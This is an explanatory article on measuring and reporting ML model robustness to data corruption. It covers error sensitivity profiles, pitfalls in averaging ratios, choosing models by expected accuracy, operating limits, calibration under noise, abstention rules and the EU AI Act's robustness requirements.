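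On Beijing air-quality data and wind-turbine data, the foundation model Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio of the seven models. But on clean data, it only matched a forecast that repeats the last reading for air quality, and did worse than that forecast for the wind turbine. Conversely, PatchTST had the lowest clean error on road traffic data but the second-highest ratio, and another model had a lower error under faults.

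Windmann and colleagues therefore report the clean error, the error under the worst fault and the ratio of the second to the first. They say that none of the three can replace the others. But any two are enough to calculate the third. For the wind turbine, the last-value forecast had a clean error of 0.389 and a ratio of 1.32, so its error under the worst fault was 0.514.

### The Error Sensitivity Profile

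Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, uses several numbers for each curve. The profile describes how a model's performance p changes as errors in the training data increase, while the test data stay clean. It has three parts:

- The error–performance correlation is the correlation between severity and performance with its sign reversed. It is 1 if performance falls in a straight line and −1 if performance rises in one.
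- The area measures the average gain or loss relative to the clean performance p₀. If e is the share of corrupted values and e_max its highest level, the formula is ∫(p(e) − p₀) de / (p₀ × e_max).
- The slopes describe each stretch over which the curve only rises or only falls.

Suppose that F1 is 0.60, 0.58, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.40 when 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the values are wrong. The correlation measure is 0.92 and the area is −12.5%. For every 10 percentage points of errors added, F1 falls by 0.025 on average up to 40%, rises by 0.01 between 40% and 60%, and falls by 0.06 between 60% and 80%.

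Each part misses different features of the curve. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the fall, so a straight drop from 0.600 to 0.599 also gives 1. The area can be zero if gains at some levels cancel losses at others. The slopes would show this, but with only five levels, many are calculated from two points. Maurino calculates the profile for each of 30 repeats and averages the parts, but the slopes are difficult to average if the curve changes direction at different places in different repeats.

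The main experiment used 12,330 visits to an online shop, of which 15.5% ended in a purchase. Maurino trained 14 types of model to predict purchases and damaged the training data in various ways, such as by adding outliers to one feature. This gave 728 scenarios, each a combination of model, type of error and affected features.

A scenario counted as important if F1 with 80% corruption differed significantly from clean F1, after a correction for the large number of tests, and the average area was above 5% or below −5%. Only 44 scenarios met both criteria, and in 40 of them (91%) the area was positive, so corruption seemed to improve the model. When the area limit was 3%, 115 scenarios passed, and when it was 10%, 36 passed. Maurino reports the same overall pattern with these limits.

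A second dataset, with 1,000 German credit records, gave a similar result. Of 980 scenarios, 77 passed the filters, and 86% of those had a positive area.

### Why did corruption seem to help?

The most striking case is a model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts its weights after each training example. With outliers in the time visitors spent on administrative pages, the model had an average area of +86.9%. Its F1 score rose sharply, stayed high until 60% of the values were corrupted, and then collapsed.

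Such a large gain requires a poor baseline. F1 can't exceed 1, so a gain of 86.9% means that clean F1 was 0.54 or lower in at least one repeat. The true figure was probably much lower. In *Predicting E-Commerce Purchase Intention Using Machine Learning*, the best of several models reached an F1 of 0.633 on this dataset. If the corrupted SGD models did no better than that on average, at least one repeat had a clean F1 of 0.34 or less, compared with 0.27 for predicting a purchase on every visit.

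Maurino divides each repeat by its own baseline before averaging, which can also create false gains. Suppose a learner's F1 is 0.10 in half of its runs and 0.50 in the other half, entirely by luck, and that damage has no effect. Its average F1 is then 0.30 at every severity. But the ratio of the damaged score to the clean score from the same repeat will be 1 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time and 0.2 a quarter of the time. These ratios average 1.8, so damage appears to raise F1 by 80%. The error arises because a gain can exceed 100% but a loss can't.

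Medical researchers have met the same problem. In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) studied patients who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. For each patient, they divided the extra symptoms on a placebo by the extra symptoms on statins. Some patients had almost no extra symptoms on statins, so their denominators were close to zero. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62.3 to 66.7. When the researchers pooled the patients before dividing, the ratio was 0.90.

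A scenario would rarely pass Maurino's significance test by chance, so the corruption probably did affect most of the selected models. But the test compares only clean data with 80% corruption, while the area covers all levels, so the test can't show that a gain at 20% or 40% is real. A scenario could even pass because F1 fell sharply at 80%, yet still count as an improvement based on its average across all levels.

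Most of the selected cases also come from a single learner, SGD, which accounts for 34 of the 44. Assuming the scenarios were spread evenly over the 14 types of model, 34 of SGD's 52 scenarios passed the filters, but only 10 of the other models' 676 did. On the credit data, SGD accounts for 47 of the 77 selected cases. It reacted even to errors in unimportant features.

The settings may explain some of this instability. The SGD guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, warns that the method is sensitive to the scale of the features and strongly recommends rescaling them. Maurino used the default settings of another library, PyCaret, which don't rescale features, according to PyCaret's *Scale and Transform*. Without rescaling, a feature measured in seconds can cause much larger adjustments than one measured as a rate. Maurino attributes the instability to SGD's step-by-step updates, which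 lack the averaging of methods that combine many models, but acknowledges that default settings may distort some profiles. Repeating the experiment with rescaled features would show how much of the instability remains.

The 91% covers only the scenarios that passed the filters, so the result is less general than it looks. The filters excluded 94% of the 728 scenarios because the change was too small or too uncertain. The 40 apparent improvements make up only 5.5% of the total.

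Maurino suggests class imbalance as a different cause. Outliers may happen to move the rare class away from the common one, which would have a similar effect to adding more examples of the rare class. As evidence, Maurino notes that positive areas were less frequent on the credit data (86%), where the classes are less imbalanced. But the difference is only 5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 6 points if the scenarios were independent, so it may be due to chance.

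Imbalance could matter in a simpler way if corruption makes a model predict purchases more often. Suppose that on clean data the model finds 30% of the buyers and 70% of its purchase predictions are right, which gives an F1 of 0.42. On corrupted data it might find 60% of the buyers, with 55% of its purchase predictions right, and F1 would rise to 0.57. The model may still be no better at telling buyers from other visitors. A curve of AUC would help show whether the model had improved or only its cut-off had shifted.

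### What to report with the number

In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) propose a standard report for models that use industrial sensor data. For each realistic fault, the report compares every performance measure with its value on the normal test data. For simulated faults, it also includes either the full curve or a combined score and identifies the faults that do the most harm.

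The full curve is the better choice, because readers can calculate most of the summary measures from it but can't recover the curve from a score. If there is room for only one summary number, these details prevent the worst misunderstandings:

- The clean performance and the performance at one or more stated severities, in their original units. A ratio of 1.9 means little without them.
- The chance level or the score of a simple rule, such as repeating the last reading.
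- The range of severities and, if the summary depends on a limit, the reason for choosing it.
- The method of combining repeats, with an interval for the uncertainty. Averaging the scores before dividing avoids the false gains that come from a few very low baselines.
- The number of scenarios before and after any filter.

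## How should a robustness curve guide a decision?

A robustness curve gives a model's accuracy at each severity, but choosing a model also requires an estimate of how often each severity occurs. If a share w(s) of the inputs has severity s, then

expected accuracy = sum of w(s) × A(s) over all severities.

Suppose that 70% of a hospital's x₁ readings are free of noise, 20% contain noise of s = 1 and 10% contain noise of s = 2. The small classifier's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 92.1% + 0.2 × 87.6% + 0.1 × 79.3%, or 89.9%. Reading the curve at the average severity, s = 0.4, would give 91.3%, which is too high because the few very noisy readings reduce accuracy disproportionately. The area under the curve can't replace this weighted average, because it treats all severities as equally common.

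### Two curves that cross

Frequency matters most when two curves cross. Model A scores 95% on clean inputs and 70% on degraded ones, while model B scores 90% and 85%. If a share q of the inputs is degraded, the expected accuracies are

A: (95 − 25q)%, B: (90 − 5q)%.

The two are equal at q = 0.25, so A is better only while fewer than 25% of inputs are degraded.

The answer changes if errors on degraded inputs cost more, for instance because the readings are worst in emergencies. For every 100 clean inputs, A makes 5 fewer errors than B, and for every 100 degraded inputs it makes 15 more. If an error on a degraded input costs k times as much as one on a clean input, A is the cheaper choice only when

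q < 1/(1 + 3k).

With k = 3 the limit drops from 25% to 10%, and with k = 10 it drops to 3.2%.

When degraded inputs arrive in bursts, expected accuracy stays the same, but the decision can still change. Suppose a clinic has 100 inputs a day, 10% of them degraded. If the degraded inputs arrive evenly, model A makes 7.5 errors a day on average and model B makes 10.5. If instead a sensor fails on one day in ten and degrades every input that day, the long-run averages don't change, but A makes about 30 errors on a bad day and B about 15. Staff who can correct only 20 errors a day could usually cope with B's bad days but not with A's.

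If the staff notice the failure, they can use A on normal days and B on bad ones. Expected accuracy is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94.0%, compared with 92.5% for A alone and 89.5% for B alone.

Bursts also make q harder to estimate. A month of records contains 3,000 inputs but only 30 days on which the sensor could have failed. The standard error of the estimated share is therefore 5.5 percentage points, ten times what it would be if each input were degraded independently.

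### Faults on a power line

Protective relays have to recognize short circuits on power lines within milliseconds. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compares models for two protection tasks on 9,022 simulated events. Classification means identifying which of ten types of short circuit, if any, begins within a 20-millisecond window of measurements, and localization means estimating how far along the line the short circuit is.

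The researchers trained a simple neural network and a gradient boosting model on clean data and damaged only the test data. They added noise, shifted the relays' measurements in time relative to one another, and clipped the current at a fraction of its peak. Clipping is a simple imitation of saturation, in which the device measuring the current can't register its full strength.

The table gives the average F1 over all classes for classification (higher is better) and the average error as a percentage of line length for localization (lower is better):

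| Test data | F1, network | F1, boosting | Location error, network | Location error, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.991 | 0.745 | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 0.989 | 0.592 | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| Noise at 10 dB | 0.982 | 0.274 | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Current clipped at 50% of peak | 0.982 | 0.682 | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Current clipped at 30% of peak | 0.959 | 0.534 | 24.4% | 20.6% |
| Time shift of 4 samples (0.6 ms) | 0.983 | 0.682 | 15.1% | 15.3% |

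Boosting loses far more performance than the network in classification, especially under noise, but the network loses more in localization. Its localization error grows by a factor of up to 2.4, compared with 1.4 for boosting. Oelhaf and colleagues conclude that performance on clean data isn't enough to rank models for use.

But the network does better in every classification test, and in localization it does worse than boosting only under the strongest clipping. If every fault were either clean or clipped at 30%, more than about 55% would have to be clipped for boosting to have the lower average location error. The network is therefore the better choice for both tasks unless severe clipping is very common.

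Part of boosting's disadvantage comes from the settings. The noise results use a window every 5 milliseconds, and on clean data boosting's F1 rose by more than 0.22 when the researchers took one every 10 or 20 milliseconds instead. The researchers also didn't test a strong competitor on damaged data. This conventional method, which combines measurements from both ends of the line, had a location error of only 5.4% on clean data, although it also received the line's electrical properties and the type of fault.

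### Operating limits and monitoring

An operating limit is the highest severity at which a team allows a model to run. To set one, the team chooses the lowest acceptable accuracy and finds the severity at which the curve's lower confidence bound first drops below that accuracy.

For the small classifier with noise in x₁, requiring at least 85% accuracy limits s to 1.3 if the curve is known exactly. With 1,000 test patients, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 1.8 points below the measured accuracy. The measured accuracy must therefore be at least 86.8%, which lowers the limit to about s = 1.1. Testing 10,000 patients would raise the limit to 1.2.

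Correct answers often arrive too late for a team to monitor accuracy directly, but the team can monitor severity. Missing values are easy to count. A laboratory can estimate noise by measuring one reference sample repeatedly and calculating the standard deviation of the readings. With 20 repeats, this estimate has a standard error of about 16%, so noise of 1.1 could easily appear to be 0.9. An alarm should therefore go off somewhat below the operating limit.

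The spread of the patients' own readings is a less reliable signal because it also depends on who the patients are. The variance of x₁ is normally 2. If the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 10%, the variance drops to 1.36. Noise of s = 0.8 would bring it back to 2, so someone monitoring only the variance would miss the noise.

An operating limit covers only the kind of damage tested. If a clerk swaps two patients' results, for example, every value still looks normal. To catch such errors, the team has to check a sample of cases against correct answers periodically.

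### Noise and missing values together

The losses on two separate curves don't simply add up when both kinds of damage occur together. Noise of s = 2 in x₁ costs the small classifier 12.8 points of accuracy, and losing half of the values of either measurement at random costs 4.0 points if a program fills in the mean. Adding the two gives 16.8 points, but the actual loss depends on which values are missing:

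| Damage | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in x₁ | 79.3% | 12.8 points |
| Noise in x₁, half of x₁ missing | 81.7% | 10.4 points |
| Noise in x₁, half of x₂ missing | 73.3% | 18.9 points |

Losing half of the noisy x₁ readings raises accuracy, because the classifier gives them too much weight and does better with x₂ alone (84.1%). Losing x₂ does more harm than usual, because the classifier then has only the noisy x₁ and is right for 67.3% of the affected patients.

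Testing every combination is rarely practical. Five kinds of damage at five levels each, including zero, give 3,125 combinations. A team can test only the faults that are likely to occur together, such as the noise and gaps that a failing battery might cause. The power-line study tested each kind of damage separately, so its results can't show how the models would handle noise and saturation at once.

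### When should a model decline to answer?

A model can pass difficult cases to a person instead of answering. If a referral is a fraction c as bad as a wrong answer, referring the case is better whenever the chance of an error exceeds c.

The small classifier can calculate the chance that a prediction is wrong, because on clean data the odds of illness are e^(2(x₁ + x₂)). For the patient with readings of 1.3 and −0.4, a prediction of illness has a 14.2% chance of being wrong. If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should decline to predict whenever that chance is above 10%, as it is for this patient. It then declines when x₁ + x₂ is between −1.10 and 1.10, which covers 24.8% of patients, and is right for 98.1% of the rest.

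The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Damage to the data can destroy calibration. This table compares the small classifier's average confidence with its accuracy when it keeps using the formula for clean data:

| Damage to x₁ | Average confidence | Accuracy |
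|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Half of values missing, mean filled in | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Noise, s = 2 | 92.1% | 79.3% |
| Noise, s = 4 | 94.2% | 68.1% |

Confidence falls along with accuracy when values are missing, because filling in 0 leaves only the evidence from x₂. Under noise, confidence stays the same or rises, because large errors push many sums far from zero and the formula gives high confidence to such sums.

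Declining to answer then gives much less protection. At s = 2 the classifier declines for 25.3% of patients, almost the same share as before, but its accuracy on the rest drops from 98.1% to 86.2%. To keep every answer's chance of error below 10%, it would have to decline for 69% of patients.

A team that knows the noise level can correct the probabilities. At s = 2 the odds of illness are e^(2(x₁ + x₂)/3), so the exponent is a third of the one in the formula for clean data. The correction makes the confidence accurate without changing any prediction. Plotting average confidence alongside accuracy on the robustness curve would show the severity at which the probabilities need correcting.

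### Ranking predictions by reliability

A team that refers a fixed share of cases only needs to rank them by reliability and doesn't need exact probabilities. An accuracy–rejection curve tests such a ranking. The researcher removes the predictions ranked least reliable first and plots the accuracy of the rest against the share removed. If the ranking is good, the curve rises quickly.

The usual rankings use uncertainty measures, such as the model's probability of being wrong or the disagreement among retrained copies of it. Detavernier and De Bock (*Robustness quantification*, 2025) instead proposed measuring how much the model's learned probabilities could change before its answer changed.

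One version of their measure replaces a share ε of the model's probability distribution with any other distribution and finds the smallest ε that can reverse the prediction. If Δ is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, each taken jointly with the patient's features, then

ε = Δ/(1 + Δ).

Suppose the model estimates that 6% of all patients have a certain set of features and are ill, while 2% have the same features and are healthy. It predicts illness with 75% confidence, and ε = 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%. For a rarer set of features with shares of 0.6% and 0.2%, the confidence is also 75%, but ε is only 0.4%, so a much smaller mistake in what the model has learned could reverse the prediction.

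Detavernier and De Bock first tested this on artificial data with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. They used 25, 50 or 100 training examples and varied how much the training data differed from the test data. The uncertainty measures became less useful as the training sets shrank and the difference grew. The robustness measures were less affected and became considerably less useful only in the hardest setting.

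*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) extended the comparison to 14 real datasets, using the area under the accuracy–rejection curve to compare six uncertainty measures with two robustness measures. For naive Bayes, a "local" robustness measure, which varies each of the model's component probabilities separately, gave the best ranking on 6 datasets. With only 50 training examples and 20% of the training feature values replaced by wrong ones, it gave the best ranking on 9.

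The differences were small, however. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the area for the local measure was 0.887 under normal conditions, below the 0.896 for total uncertainty, an ensemble measure. With few examples and noisy features, the local measure had the larger area, 0.842 against 0.834. The test data stayed clean, so the experiment doesn't show how well the measures work when noise appears only once the model is in use.

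A follow-up on 11 datasets, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), shows that a model's own confidence can rank its predictions badly. Generative forests are related to random forests but also model how the features are distributed. Their accuracy was 85.3% on the 75% of cases with the highest confidence, but only 81.4% on the top 10%. Ranking cases by the best robustness measure instead gave 90.5% accuracy on the top 10%, and ranking them by an uncertainty measure based on retrained copies of the model gave 91.7%.

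This experiment added no noise. Detavernier and De Bock didn't name a best measure, because which one did best depended on the model and the share of cases rejected. The robustness measures don't require retraining, but they only rank predictions, so a team still needs cases with known answers to decide how many to refer.

### What does the law require?

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. High-risk systems include some used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and backup or fail-safe plans can help achieve this. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

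Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy, list severities to test or require a robustness curve. Its rule on declaring performance mentions accuracy but not robustness. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

These obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists medical devices, toys and lifts among the regulated products, but says that the amendment excludes AI in machinery from the high-risk rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in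 preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

Those standards are meant to explain how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that systems following it meet the corresponding requirements. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard on quality management as published and the series on trustworthy AI as still in development. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives January 2027 as the date for a draft of the part on accuracy and robustness.

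An existing international standard, described in Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods rather than robustness curves. These methods prove mathematically that a neural network has a certain robustness property, such as giving the same answer for every input within a set range. For now, providers therefore have to choose and justify their own corruptions, severity levels and minimum accuracy.
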